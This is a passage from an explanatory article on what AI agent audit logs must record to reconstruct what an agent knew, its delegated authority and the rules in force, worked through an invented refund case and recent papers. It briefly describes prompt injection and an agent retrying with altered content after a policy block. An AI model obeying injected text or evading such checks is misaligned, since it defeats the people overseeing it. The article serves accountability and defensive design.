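# What audit logs for AI agents must record to reconstruct knowledge, authority and constraints

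## What an agent's audit log has to explain

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, over many steps. Companies use agents to write code, search files, answer customers and pay out money. An audit log is a record of events that an organisation keeps so that someone other than the log's writer can later check what happened. Ordinary software has had audit logs for decades, and a typical entry records only the time, the operation, the account that performed it, and whether it succeeded.

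That is often enough when a person took the action or a fixed program ran a routine job. When an agent acted, an investigator usually also needs to know what information the agent had when it chose the action, whose authority it acted under, and which rules bound it at that moment. An entry that reads "succeeded" records none of this.

### The parts of an agent

A language model takes in text and produces text, so it cannot issue a refund by itself. Anthropic's engineering guide *Building effective agents* starts from a model with retrieval, tools and memory added. A tool is an operation the model can request, such as looking up an order or issuing a payment. The model writes the request with its arguments (an order number, an amount, a destination), other software runs it, and the result goes into the model's next input, which it uses to choose its next step. Memory is text that the system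 stores outside the model and can bring back in a later step or in a different session weeks afterwards.

The harness is the software that does all this fetching, running and storing. Raschka's *Components of A Coding Agent* describes it as the scaffold that manages context, tool use, prompts, state and control flow, and Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) adds guardrails. Only the harness accesses the payment system, acting on text the model produced. An investigator needs to distinguish the two because the error can be in either the model's text or the harness's handling of it.

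Some agents also hand work to other agents. In the arrangement Anthropic calls orchestrator and workers, a central model breaks a task into pieces, passes them to worker models, or sub-agents, and combines the results. A customer's request may therefore lead to an action by a sub-agent that nobody at the company instructed directly.

Anthropic's guide reserves "workflow" for systems in which code written in advance fixes the order of steps, and "agent" for systems in which the model directs its own process. An investigator can learn from a workflow's code which checks must have come before a payment. An agent's code contains only the loop, so the investigator can learn the sequence of steps only from what the system recorded during that run.

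Even a full record of an agent's steps may not show what the model had in front of it. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, its context window, and long tasks overflow it. Harnesses then replace earlier material with a summary (compaction) or cut out old tool results. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a hosted service that stores the record separately from the model's input. An append-only log, called the session, holds the events, and the harness selects from them and may transform them before the model receives them. A document can therefore be in the session log but absent from the model's input for the decision under investigation.

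### Logs, traces and audits

OpenTelemetry's *Logs*, part of the documentation of an open-source project for monitoring software, defines a log as a timestamped text record with metadata. A single line in a text file meets this definition. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets a higher standard in its glossary of security terms. It defines an *audit log* as a chronological record of system activities, including accesses and operations. Its entry for *audit trail* adds that the record must be sufficient for someone to reconstruct and examine the sequence of events around an operation, from its beginning to its result. Agents change how much a record must contain to meet this long-standing requirement.

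A trace is a set of linked events that belong to one operation. OpenTelemetry's *Observability primer* gives the example of a user loading a web page. The request passes through a gateway, a backend service and a database. Each step is called a span, and the spans together make up the trace. OpenTelemetry treats a trace as a directed graph without cycles, whose edges run between parent and child spans. For an agent, the whole run might be the root span, with each model call and tool call beneath it.

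A trace improves on scattered log lines, but its edges show only that a parent span encloses or starts its child. If an agent reads a document and then makes a payment, the two spans can appear side by side under the same parent, with nothing to show whether the payment relied on the document. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) notes that a trace records what each step did but not what it relied on, so a reader has to infer the dependencies.

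A log can also record events at too low a level. Operating systems' own audit facilities record system calls, which are a program's individual requests to do things like open a file or send data over a network. Zhang (2026) points out in *Right to History* that these records cannot attribute anything to the agent's task. An investigator may have thousands of accurate entries about files and connections and no way to tell which of them belong to the refund.

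NIST's *An Introduction to Computer Security* distinguishes the audit trail from auditing, the review and analysis of an organisation's controls. Nian and colleagues, writing much later about agents, make a finer distinction. Auditing is reconstructing behaviour, checking it against policy and assigning responsibility. Auditability is the property of a system that produces and preserves enough trustworthy evidence for that work. Without such evidence, even excellent auditors cannot audit the system. Accountability is the goal that both auditing and auditability serve.

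### Grants, policies and enforcement points

A grant is a permission to act, with a stated scope and period, that an identified person or system issues to an agent. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) explains that in the widely used OAuth framework, a dedicated authorization server issues each permission as a grant, which the agent presents as an access token. A click on "confirm" in the agent's own chat window differs from a grant because it leaves a record of an interface event, written by the system under investigation.

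A policy is a set of rules about which actions are acceptable and under what conditions. Policies change, so the question of whether an agent followed a policy is incomplete unless it specifies the version.

The enforcement point is the component that checks a proposed action against grants and policy before the action takes effect. It allows the action, blocks it, or escalates it to a person or higher authority for a decision. Nian and colleagues discuss a working example called Aegis, which sits between the model's tool request and the software that would execute it and returns allow, block or pending. They report that it added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, while a model typically needs one to thirty seconds to respond, so delay is a weak reason to leave out an enforcement point.

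Many agents act through service accounts, which belong to software and which several programs or people may share. An account name in a log therefore identifies only the credential used. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, a mail gateway recorded four emails from an agent's account, but the agent's log contained three. The account name did not show whether the agent or a person using the same account had sent the fourth.

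### Three questions, and why agents make them hard

An audit log must show what the agent knew, meaning the text and data in the model's input when it produced a given request. Knowledge in this sense implies nothing about minds or understanding. To establish the agent's authority, the log must record the delegation chain, which is the sequence of grants that leads from a person or organisation to the agent that acted. It must also record which limits and policies applied at the time, including any that somebody had changed just before.

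Nian and colleagues divide the questions differently, asking what happened, whether it complied with policy, and who or what was responsible. The answers are closer to verdicts, which an investigator can reach only after establishing the facts about information, authority and rules. Judging compliance requires knowing the rules in force, and assigning responsibility requires knowing the chain of grants. The log fields listed in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) cover much the same facts. They include the instruction behind the action, the tool's inputs and outputs, the delegation chain at the time of the call, and the enforcement point's decision with the rule it matched. They also include links from each action to what it depended on, which, according to the paper, take the most resources to record and query at scale.

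The first reason agents make the facts hard to recover is that the model chooses its steps at run time. Nian and colleagues imagine an agent that reads customer records and sends an email. An auditor sees both actions in the log, but the log omits that the agent first tried to send a different email, that a policy check blocked it, that the agent retried with altered content, and that a person approved the second attempt. Without those steps, the auditor cannot tell a clean execution from a retry that got around the policy. In a fixed program, the auditor could look up whether a retry was possible.

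An agent's permissions can also change during a task, which may last hours. A manager may tighten a limit, a security team may withdraw a credential, or an administrator may update the agent's software. If a log entry gives only the account and the time, an investigator has to guess which rules the enforcement point was applying. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) therefore recommends that the auditor's view of a record include policy versions, credential scopes, model and harness versions, and any overrides.

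An AI model receives everything it reads as text, whether it comes from the employer, a customer or a stranger's web page. Prompt injection is the placing of text in outside material so that the model treats it as an instruction. Anthropic describes an earlier design in which model-generated code ran in the same container as the credentials, so an injection only had to get the model to read its environment. The company then moved the credentials out of reach. An injection can still lead an agent to misuse a permission it properly holds, and the log entry then looks normal because it shows the right account, a valid permission and a successful action.

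*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) calls it "audit opacity" when a security team cannot establish which documents an agent read, which messages it sent, under whose authority and with what approvals, because the logs are incomplete and scattered over separate systems. The paper presents this as a threat, without data from actual incidents, and most of the literature has the same limitation. Nian and colleagues do provide data. They scanned six prominent open-source agent projects and reported 617 security findings, but they note that these are only an indirect measure of auditability. The claim that conventional logs are inadequate rests mainly on worked examples, which readers can check by trying to answer the questions from the log.

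### Three refunds

The example from here on is invented, including the agent's run, the people and the sums. The setting is fairly ordinary, since Anthropic names refunds among the actions that customer-support agents can handle through software.

A company runs a refund agent. A manager named Okafor gave the agent a grant, G1, that permits refunds of up to €500. A supervisor named Lee may approve refunds of up to €1,000. The following happens in less than eight minutes.

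| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:00 | The agent reads a support ticket and a customer's attachment, which names a new bank account. |
| 10:02:00 | Okafor reclassifies refunds above €200 as needing approval. Policy version 7 becomes version 8. |
| 10:02:40 | Refund A, for €480, executes. |
| 10:04 | The agent escalates refund B, for €900. The request names the card on file as the destination. |
| 10:06:00 | Lee approves refund B. |
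| 10:06:30 | The system pays refund B to the new bank account. |
| 10:07:00 | Okafor revokes G1, that is, withdraws the grant before it expires. |
| 10:07:20 | Refund C, for €150, executes. |

An investigator does not start with this table. The investigator starts with the company's log, which contains three lines:

```
10:02:40  refund succeeded  EUR 480.00  svc-refunds
10:06:30  refund succeeded  EUR 900.00  svc-refunds
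10:07:20  refund succeeded  EUR 150.00  svc-refunds
```

Every line of the log is true, and the log might be enough to settle a dispute about whether the company had paid the customer. But someone investigating the agent could not use it to answer the following questions.

- **Refund A.** The sum was within G1's limit, but it executed forty seconds after the company began to require approval for anything above €200. Did the enforcement point apply version 7 or version 8? Did it make its check before 10:02:00 and let the payment through afterwards? Did version 8 cover grants that Okafor had issued earlier, and did anyone approve this refund separately?
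- **Refund B.** The log has no destination, so an investigator cannot even see that there is a problem. Someone who learns of the bank account from another source still has to find out where the account details came from, whether the attachment was in the model's input at 10:06:30, and whether the model, the harness or the payment system substituted the account for the card. What did Lee see before approving, and did the approval cover a sum, or a sum paid to a particular place? The amount was above G1's limit, so a great deal hangs on that approval, and the log does not contain it.
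- **Refund C.** This is the smallest payment and the easiest to overlook. It came twenty seconds after Okafor withdrew the grant. Had the revocation reached the enforcement point by then? Was the payment already in a queue? Or did the agent hold some other grant that allowed it?

The log as a whole is also open to doubt. `svc-refunds` is a service account, and the three lines don't rule out that a person or another program used it. A log that records only successes would not show that the enforcement point had blocked a refund and the agent had tried it again. The log also omits Okafor's two changes and Lee's approval because none of them was a refund.

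Recording more of an agent's run would help, and some vendors already do this, but the log could still miss changes made in other systems. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* says that a customer can reconstruct a whole run from its session, the log of every model call, tool call and result. For the refund agent, such a log would add a great deal, including the attachment and the arguments of each payment request. But Okafor changed the policy and revoked the grant in another system, and the agent's session would contain those events only if something had passed them to the agent. To place refund A after the first change and refund C after the second, an investigator would also need the other system's records, and the two systems' clocks would have to agree to within a few seconds.

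## When a record can settle a question

Even if the company had cryptographically signed its three refund lines and an outside expert had confirmed that nobody altered them, the investigator still could not tell whether the agent had authority for refund C. Two possible histories would leave the same three lines with the same valid signature. In one, Okafor's revocation reached the enforcement point at 10:07:05 and a fault let the payment through anyway. In the other, the revocation arrived at 10:07:30, ten seconds after the payment.

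A record cannot settle a question if two histories could have produced the same record and the answer is yes in one and no in the other. Zhao and colleagues prove a version of this for audit rules. A rule that reads only the record must return the same verdict for both histories. Either definite verdict would be wrong for one of them, so a rule that never errs must return "undecidable".

### Janssen's criterion

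Janssen's technical report *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (July 2026) uses the same idea to work out what a record must contain.

By Janssen's definition, a record answers a finding when some procedure, using only the record, returns the correct yes or no in every case within the finding's scope. If no such procedure exists, hiring a better expert does not help, because the expert has only the same record.

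Janssen then restricts the criterion to yes-or-no findings about particular events, the authority behind them and the relations between them. He leaves out questions such as whether an agent is fair or robust, which depend on its behaviour over many cases.

The remaining premise is about what makes these findings true. Janssen treats each finding as a question of whether an event of type X, belonging to legal category C, stood in relation R to an event of type Y. The answer depends on the category and the relation, so a record can settle the question only if it contains both, explicitly or in an equivalent form. He calls the category information a typing, which maps a recorded event to the category that the rule is about. For example, a typing may specify that a file is personal data or that a channel leads outside the company. The relation may be that one piece of data was derived from another,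 that a grant authorised an action, or that the grant was still valid at the time.

Janssen applies this to four findings. He compares each with a bare log, which records only that an action occurred, when, and whether the system permitted it.

| Finding | What its truth depends on | What the bare log lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Did protected data leave the controlled environment? | Whether data of a protected class crossed an external boundary | The class of the data and the type of channel |
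| Was a human able to intervene? | Whether a person had the authority to intervene and a usable period in which to do it | Who held that authority, and how long they had |
| Did the information barrier hold? | Whether information derived from a restricted source reached an unrestricted destination | The link from the read to the send, and which side each was on |
| Was delegated authority valid when used? | Whether a grant existed, covered the action and was still unrevoked at that instant | The grant, its scope, any revocation, and the times of each |

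Refund C is an example of the last finding, because the log records that somebody used a permission but not the permission's state at 10:07:20.

Janssen's claim that a record needs both a typing and a relation is stronger than his examples support. For the protected-data finding he adds only types, and for delegated authority he adds only the grant and its timing. His plan for testing the criterion also allows for a finding that depends on typing alone. A safer claim is that a record must contain whatever the finding's truth depends on, and that a bare log omits categories and relations. This is enough to show that the bare log fails in all four cases.

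The information barrier is the most useful of the four because neither action is wrong in itself. Agent A has access to a deal room, which holds confidential information that could move a share price. Agent B has authority to send messages to a trading desk. The access policy permits both actions, so a monitor that checks one action at a time finds no violation. The barrier has failed only if something A read reached B's message. A plain trace contains both events but no link between them. In principle, an investigator could answer the question from a record that includes the read, the send, the side of the barrier each was on, and the chain of derivation from one to the other.

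How much the record must contain also depends on how the company defines the barrier. Security researchers sometimes use noninterference, which requires the output on the unrestricted side to stay the same whatever the secret is. Testing this requires comparing several runs, so the log of a single run cannot establish it. Taint tracking is a more practical definition. Software labels restricted data and copies the label to anything computed from it, so an investigator can look for labelled data in B's message. Janssen concedes that this misses information that passes through the model's internal state, through a summary that destroys the link to its source, or through a person who copies it from one screen to another. Language models do a lot of summarising at work, so the exception is significant.

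### Whether the criterion is trivial

Logically, the criterion comes close to saying that a record without the relevant fact cannot establish that fact. It is informative only if organisations keep records that lack these facts and competent people cannot work around the gap. Janssen accepts this and writes that the criterion may be trivial if deployed records already include the typings and relations.

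Janssen has planned an experiment to test the criterion. Three separate panels of practitioners in data protection, AI assurance and audit would judge the same cases. One panel would receive only the action log. Another would receive the log and a graph of where data came from, without legal categories. The third would receive a record with both categories and relations. For each finding, participants would answer yes, no, or "cannot determine from this record". Janssen would count the criterion as false or trivial if the panel with only the log resolved the relational findings about as often as the panel with the full record. He has reported no results. When he published the plan, he had not recruited participants or decided the size of the panels.

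An experiment in *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (Yun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) suggests how such a result could mislead. It used 64 actions from saved runs of agents working in a simulated bank. In one, the agent read a bill, then sent money to the account number on it and cited "in-3" as its basis. A table in the full record links the label in-3 to the bill. The researchers asked two language models which record each citation referred to, and in some conditions they withheld the table.

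In 28 of the 64 cases, nobody could establish the answer without the table, so the justified response was to decline. Claude Sonnet 4.6 declined in only two and made unsupported assertions in the other 26, of which 22 happened to match the full record. GPT-5.6 Luna made 21 unsupported assertions, of which 12 matched. With the table, Sonnet gave answers that the evidence supported in 24 of the 28 cases and Luna in 21. Yet over all 64 cases, Sonnet's matches with the full record rose only from 46 to 49, so the table would have seemed to make little difference if judged by correct answers alone.

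Janssen's main measure is the proportion of correct answers, and yes-or-no questions are easier to guess than sources. If the panel with the bare log did well, the criterion might be wrong, or the panel might have guessed well. His "cannot determine" option and confidence ratings should help distinguish these explanations, but his condition for giving up the criterion considers only correct answers. Yun and colleagues tested two models in one simulated environment and no human investigators. They also removed the tables deliberately, so their results do not measure how often real systems lose such links.

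### Five conditions and one missing field

Nian and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by starting from the verdict that an audit should produce. They write the verdict, *V*, as a tuple of five elements: the action (*s*), its context (*c*), whether the action complied with a stated policy (*ν*), who or what was responsible (*r*), and the protection on the supporting record (*σ*). Each element requires the system to meet one condition.

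- Action recoverability means that the record contains the actions that matter to policy, with enough detail to reconstruct them. The refund log contains all three payments and none of their destinations.
- Lifecycle coverage means that the record includes the phases around an action, such as retries, fallbacks, approvals and handovers to other agents.
- Policy checkability means that a program could determine from the record whether the action complied.
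- Responsibility attribution means that an auditor can trace the chain from the component that acted back to the person or organisation that started the task.
- Evidence integrity means that nobody could have altered the record unnoticed.

Nian and colleagues argue that an audit needs all five conditions, since a system can fail any one while meeting the others, but they have no formal proof that the list is complete. Several of the conditions have two measures. For action recoverability, these are the share of policy-relevant actions that appear in the record and the share of necessary fields that survive for each recorded action. Both are needed because a log can score perfectly on the first and close to zero on the second. Nian and colleagues do not specify what score is good enough, and they have not fully audited a deployed system using all five conditions.

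They also prove a proposition about structural policies, which are rules that a program can check, such as "tool X requires prior user approval". Checking a record against such a policy has three possible outcomes: comply, violate or undecidable. If a field that the policy requires is missing from every recorded step that could bear on the policy, the policy is undecidable from that record.

To decide the policy, an auditor has to recover each field in *F* from at least one relevant step. If one of those fields is missing from every relevant step, combining the steps cannot recover it, so the auditor cannot decide the policy. Logging more steps in the same format does not help, because each new entry lacks the same field.

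Nian and colleagues fairly call this "not a deep result", but it has a large practical effect. The refund log's format, chosen before the agent made its first payment, has no field for the destination, so an investigator cannot check compliance with rules that refunds must return to the card on file, that new bank accounts need a second check, or that no account may receive two refunds in a day.

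The proof depends heavily on the word "required", but whether a fact is required can depend on what else the log shows. In a medical privacy example from *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs* (Garg, Jia and Datta, 2011), a hospital may send a patient's health information to someone only if the recipient is the patient's doctor and the purpose is treatment, or if the patient has already consented. If the log shows consent, the auditor does not need to know whether the recipient was the patient's doctor. Otherwise, the recipient's role may determine whether the disclosure was allowed.

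An incomplete record can also establish a violation. If a rule limits refunds to €500 and also requires payment to the card on file, a €900 refund breaks it wherever the money went. A field is therefore required only when, without it, the action could have either followed or broken the rule. Under the same policy, the fields required can differ from one refund to the next.

Garg and colleagues treat each fact about a log as true, false or unknown. Their algorithm checks as much of the policy as the log allows and returns a shorter policy containing only the conditions it could not resolve. An auditor can see from these conditions what information is missing and check them when it arrives, so an undecidable verdict can be temporary. For the 84 clauses of the US HIPAA Privacy Rule that deal with sending information, the researchers estimate that a program could resolve every condition in 17,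 and at least 80% of the conditions in another 24. Some of the remaining conditions depend on human judgement, such as whether a hospital believed that a death was suspicious.

### Logging everything and interpreting it later

For typings, a company can often store everything now and leave the interpretation until somebody asks. If the log holds the full text of an email and its attachment, an analyst can decide months later that the attachment was personal data. Nobody needs to add that label at the time, and Janssen's allowance for an equivalent form covers this case. If the log had stored the destination of refund B, the investigator could compare it with the company's record of the card.

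The plan fails when a fact never entered the log. Nian and colleagues point out that no later analysis can restore a field that every entry omitted and that left no trace in the surviving content. Logging "everything" in practice also means logging only what one system can observe, and the refund agent's harness could not observe Okafor's revocation. Janssen therefore predicts that adding more logs without categories and relations will bring diminishing returns, though nobody has tested that prediction either.

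*An Audit Logic for Accountability* (Cederquist, Corin and colleagues, 2005) describes a system built around facts that can stop being true. Its "agents" are any parties that share data under agreed policies, and they can act without first showing that they are allowed to. An authority may later demand a formal proof that a policy allowed the action. To make that proof possible, an agent can log the action together with the conditions that held at the time and the obligations attached to it. In the paper's example, a policy permits people over 21 to drink alcohol if they pay $10. The log entry for a beer contains certified facts about the drinker's age and the beverage, and a reference to the payment.

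A proof that an action was permitted may use only conditions and obligations that the agent logged with the action. Cederquist and colleagues give the example of a permission that applies only between 4 and 4:30 in the afternoon. An agent that acted within that half hour but logged nothing cannot prove at a later audit that it acted in time, even though it did nothing wrong.

This approach is a clear precursor to the current proposals, since it records the facts behind a permission beside the action that used it. It would not have resolved refund C, because the paper leaves revocation to future research. An agent that needs a justification and cannot produce one fails the audit. That may be a sensible incentive to keep records, but an investigation cannot conclude from a missing proof that the action was forbidden.

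### Claims about many actions

Zhao and colleagues keep "undecidable" as a separate verdict and apply it to companies' general claims about their agents. They call a claim auditable when four things are in place before anyone reaches a verdict: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the required records with a named writer for each, and the rule for deciding. The auditor must also be able to obtain those records. The claim "our agent is safe" does not meet these conditions, so it is not auditable, whatever the logs contain.

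An auditor can reach one of three verdicts on a claim that every action met a policy. The claim is contradicted if the records establish that at least one action within its scope broke the policy. It is supported if the records show that they captured every such action and that each one complied. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor should name the missing record.

Zhao and colleagues use a made-up teaching example, for which no agent was run. A firm has an agent that summarises documents and emails them, and the firm claims that "a person approves every external email". Zhao and colleagues rewrite this as a claim that an auditor can check: every email with an attachment that the agent sent to an outside address in March 2026 met version 3 of policy P-7. Under that policy, a person must approve a grant before the email is sent, and the grant must name the recipient and the attachment's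 hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the file does. The new claim is narrower than the firm's because it leaves out emails without attachments and lets a person approve a batch at once. The agent keeps its own log, an authorization server records grants, and a mail gateway records deliveries. They then examine the case under five states of evidence.

In state A, the auditor has only the agent's configuration, which lets the agent email any domain and includes an approval step. The auditor can tell from this what the agent could do but not what it sent in March, and so cannot decide whether the claim is true.

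In state B, three records match for one email. The authorization server logged at 10:02:11 that a user approved a grant for a particular recipient and attachment. The agent's log identifies that grant, and the gateway logged a delivery at 10:02:15 to the same recipient, with a matching hash. These records show that this email complied, but establishing the claim about March requires the same match for every other delivery.

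State C concerns an email to a press address. The agent's log records a click on "confirm" in the agent's own chat window but no grant. The gateway confirms the delivery, and the authorization server's log, which is complete for the relevant period, contains no grant that covers it. The email violated P-7, which alone contradicts the claim about the whole month. The verdict does not establish what the user meant by clicking.

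In state D, another email also has no grant in any surviving record, but the firm lost the server's log for that hour when it moved its storage. A grant may have existed, so the verdict for this email is undecidable. An auditor who reported a violation would be wrongly treating the missing log as proof that there was no grant. The auditor should report the lost log as a separate failing.

In State E, the mismatch already mentioned, the gateway recorded four emails and the agent's log recorded three. The log's valid signature authenticates those three entries but proves nothing about the fourth email. No grant matches that email, but P-7 in this claim covers only what the agent sent, so the verdict is undecidable until another record identifies the sender.

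Contradicting a claim is therefore much easier than supporting it. One authenticated violation is enough to contradict it, provided that the log in which a grant should appear is complete. Supporting the claim requires ruling out violations that nobody recorded. If the agent could have sent one more unapproved email without changing any record outside its operator's control, no sound rule can return "supported". Zhao and colleagues prove this under the simplifying assumptions that the audited party may omit actions from its log but never invents them, and that the independent systems accurately record whatever passes through them. They have not tested the method on real records, but they describe how to do so by planting known violations, deleting some of the evidence, and scoring the verdicts, including correct "undecidable" ones.

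The refund company could write its own claim in this form, for instance that every refund the agent paid that day complied with the policy version in force at the moment of payment. With this wording, a check made before 10:02:00 would not excuse a payment made at 10:02:40, which resolves one of the doubts about refund A. The investigator would still have to establish whether version 8 applied to grants Okafor had issued earlier. If it did, if the agent made the payment, and if a complete record of approvals contained none for refund A, that refund would contradict the claim, whatever the investigator later learned about B and C.

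### What a well-formed record can still get wrong

A record can meet all of these requirements and still be false. Janssen acknowledges that a record that meets his criterion may be incomplete, selectively edited or wrongly typed, and he claims only that someone could read it as evidence for the finding.

In *Record Sufficiency*, Brandes (2026) distinguishes four questions about the record of a decision, such as accepting a label for a dataset or releasing an image for a campaign: whether the record has the required form, whether its answers are specific enough to use, whether they are true, and whether the decision was a good one. General automatic checks can settle only the first. A reader has to judge whether the answers are specific enough, and checking whether they are true requires evidence from outside the record.

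Brandes shows that checking a record's form can catch very little. He made 164 faulty variants of three invented records, each with one defect, and ran them through a validator for a record format he had designed earlier. The validator rejected every variant with a required field deleted and accepted all the others. It also accepted a record whose claim, rule, scope, limits and route of challenge were all empty. Because Brandes tested only one format and chose the defects himself, these results don't show how often real records fail.

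Brandes also examined 25 real statements in which online platforms gave reasons for restricting content, as the EU's Digital Services Act requires. Eighteen had no free text explaining why the item fell under the rule. The sample is small, and a language model did the coding, though Brandes checked it. Still, the result suggests that organisations can file a record with the expected fields and leave out the reasoning a later reader would need.

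A record of refund B could name Lee as the approver, link the approval to the payment, and classify the destination as the customer's verified account. It would then have the typing and the relation that Janssen asks for. But if the harness had copied that classification from the customer's attachment, the record could be wrong with no visible sign of the error. To check, the investigator would need the bank details the company held before 10:00 and a copy of what Lee saw on the approval screen.

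## Action graphs: linking each action to its causes

To check refund B, an investigator has to find the few records that bear on that payment among everything the company stored that morning. This is much easier if the company also stored the connections between events. An action graph stores these connections as a directed graph whose nodes are actions, data and decisions. Each edge runs from a node to something it depended on, and its type indicates the kind of dependence.

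### Nodes and edges

*PROV-DM* (2013), from the web standards consortium W3C, is a well-established vocabulary for such graphs. It has three types of node. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file. An activity takes place over time and uses or produces entities. An agent bears some responsibility for an activity, so Okafor, the company and the refund agent are all agents in PROV's sense.

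A graph of the refund agent's work needs nodes for requests, data items, model decisions, tool calls, denials, approvals and outcomes. In PROV terms, model decisions and tool calls are activities. The rest can be entities if the company treats each approval or denial as a document produced by a person's review or the enforcement point's check. Five types of edge connect the nodes.

| Edge | PROV relation | Example from refund B |
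|---|---|---|
| used | `used` | The model's decision used the ticket |
| produced by | `wasGeneratedBy` | The payment call produced the €900 transfer |
| triggered by | `wasStartedBy` | The customer's ticket set off the run |
| delegated by | `actedOnBehalfOf` | The agent acted for Okafor under G1 |
| authorised by | none | Lee's approval covered the payment |

PROV has a relation for delegation, in which the party who delegates keeps some responsibility for the outcome. It has no relation linking a single action to the permission for it, although users can add their own relations. *Action Evidence Graphs and Evidence Policy Replay for High-Risk Agent Actions (EP-AEG)* (Schrock, 2026) proposes nine relations for evidence about agents' actions, including "authorizes", "permits", "revokes" and "supersedes". It is one person's draft, submitted to the body that sets internet standards, and has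 no official standing.

An edge to a cause differs from an edge to a justification. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a false item in an agent's memory can cause an action without justifying it. The survey covers 71 works on tracing what agents do, and none of the benchmarks it catalogues tests the whole chain from sources to final action, so published scores do not measure how well a complete action graph would work.

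### Lists, call trees and timestamps

With a list of events, readers must infer how the events are connected. A tree of nested calls, the usual form of an OpenTelemetry trace, records which call started which, but each call can have only one parent. Refund B's payment depended on a model decision, the source of the bank account number, and Lee's approval. Lee gave that approval outside the agent's run, so it may not appear in the tree.

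W3C's definition of usage implies that an entity could not have affected an activity before the activity began to use it, so timestamps can rule out causes but cannot establish them. The agent read the customer's attachment at 10:00, before all three refunds, so the attachment could have influenced any of them. The timing doesn't show which refunds, if any, relied on it.

### Denied, failed and retried actions

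An action graph should include denied requests as well as successful actions. Without them, a retry that got past a check looks like a first attempt. A denial can also be a cause. The harness usually returns the refusal to the model before it chooses its next step, so the next request depends on the denial just as it might depend on a document. If the graph records both requests, an investigator can compare them and see what the agent changed.

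*Metis* (Yu, 2026) describes a harness that treats a run as a graph of typed events, with edges for permission decisions, scheduling, results and changes in the run's state. The harness is meant to pair every tool request it accepts with a result under the same identifier, even if the enforcement point denies the request, the user cancels it or the tool crashes. If an interruption leaves a request without a result, the harness adds a stub that marks the request as interrupted. If the request was a payment, the stub would not show whether the money had been sent.

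Yu ran ten test cases, most of them with deliberate faults, and three exposed problems. In one, a tool wrote data and then failed, but the data remained, so an investigator could not assume that a failed action had no effect. In another, two requests shared an identifier, so their two results shared it too. The third combined a duplicate identifier with a restart, and one of the requests had no result of its own. Duplicates matter because Metis does not store its graph, so someone has to rebuild it from the events and their identifiers. Every retry therefore needs a new identifier and an edge to the attempt it replaced.

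Yu tested his own software, and the cases cover a single harness. Metis's graph also has no edges that record where data came from. It could help show that refund B had permission to run, but not where the account number came from.

### Searching backwards from refund B

Security analysts already search graphs of this kind. *Minos* (2026) describes the standard procedure, in which an analyst starts from an event that an intrusion detector has flagged and traces backwards to find where the attacker got in. At each node, the analyst follows the edges to whatever that node depended on, ignores anything that happened too late to have affected it, and repeats this until no recorded cause remains.

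Suppose the refund company had kept the following graph for refund B.

| Node | Edge | Depended on |
|---|---|---|
| €900 transfer to the new account | produced by | Payment call, 10:06:30 |
| Payment call | used | Payment request |
| Payment call | authorised by | Lee's approval, 10:06:00 |
| Payment request | produced by | Model decision |
| Model decision | used | Ticket, attachment, card record, notice of approval |
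| Attachment | produced by | Customer's upload |
| Lee's approval | produced by | Lee's review |
| Lee's review | used | Escalation request, 10:04 |

1. The investigator starts at the transfer and goes to the payment call. Its arguments already contain the new account, so the payment system did not substitute it.
2. The call used the payment request that the model wrote. That request contains the same account, which clears the harness as well.
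3. The model decision behind the request used four items. The investigator searches all four for the account number and finds it only in the attachment.
4. The attachment came from the customer's upload. The company has no record of anything earlier, so this branch ends.
5. The investigator returns to the payment call and follows the other branch, through Lee's approval and review to the escalation request. It names the card on file.

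The account number went from the attachment to the payment without passing through Lee's review. The investigator has to compare the two branches to learn this, because no single entry in the graph records it.

Step 3 relies on matching text. A bank account number is long enough that a chance match is very unlikely, but a search for "900" might find several unrelated items. If the ticket had also contained the account number, the search would have returned both documents, and the investigator could not have told which one the model copied. The path also does not explain why the model chose this account over the card. The attachment may have contained an injected instruction, or the model may have made a mistake. The edges from the model decision also depend on an accurate record of its input, which a context snapshot is meant to provide.

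Finer edges would save some of this work. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) draws a separate edge for each argument of a tool call, so the destination of a payment would have its own recorded source. It also counts how many untrusted retrievals in a row a value passed through, and treats two or more as the sign of an injection routed through intermediate steps to hide its origin. If an argument's source identifier matches no node, Agent-Sentry labels the source unknown and assumes the worst. That rule is sensible for blocking a payment, but an investigator can't decide a finding when the source is unknown.

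### When every output depends on every input

The search was short because the model decision had only four inputs and the investigator had a distinctive string to look for. Researchers who study computer break-ins have long dealt with much harder searches. One of their early tools, King and colleagues' BackTracker, built a graph by tracing events backwards from an alert. *SherAgent* (2026) recounts that BackTracker's coarse records led to what the field calls dependency explosion.

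An operating system can observe which files a program reads and writes, but not which reads the program relied on for a given write. *A Comprehensive Survey on the State-of-the-art Data Provenance Approaches for Security Enforcement* (2021) explains that the cautious assumption is that each output depends on all earlier inputs. Under this assumption, a program that alternates a thousand reads with a thousand writes has 500,500 dependencies, even if each write needed only one read. *HADES* (2024) describes the result as a dense graph full of false dependencies. A backward search from almost any node in such a graph leads to nearly everything that came earlier.

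A language model poses the same difficulty, since the harness can observe its input and output but not which parts of the input affected the output. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026), which is about erasing material from a model's stored conversations, cautiously treats every message in the context as tainting the response, so its graph has an edge from each message to the response. If the refund agent handled all three refunds in one conversation, the customer's attachment would be an ancestor of refunds A and C too. Compaction would make this worse, because a summary depends on everything it condenses and every later decision depends on the summary.

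W3C anticipated the problem with the example of an artist who mixes some paint that never reaches the canvas. The artist used the paint and produced the picture, but the picture does not derive from that paint. Use followed by production is therefore necessary for derivation but "not sufficient", and in PROV, W3C leaves it to others to decide when derivation has occurred.

A path of coarse edges proves little, but the edges are still worth keeping because they can rule out a source. If the record of inputs is complete and no path leads from the attachment to a decision, directly or through a summary, the model did not take the account number from the attachment when it made that decision.

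### What finer edges cost

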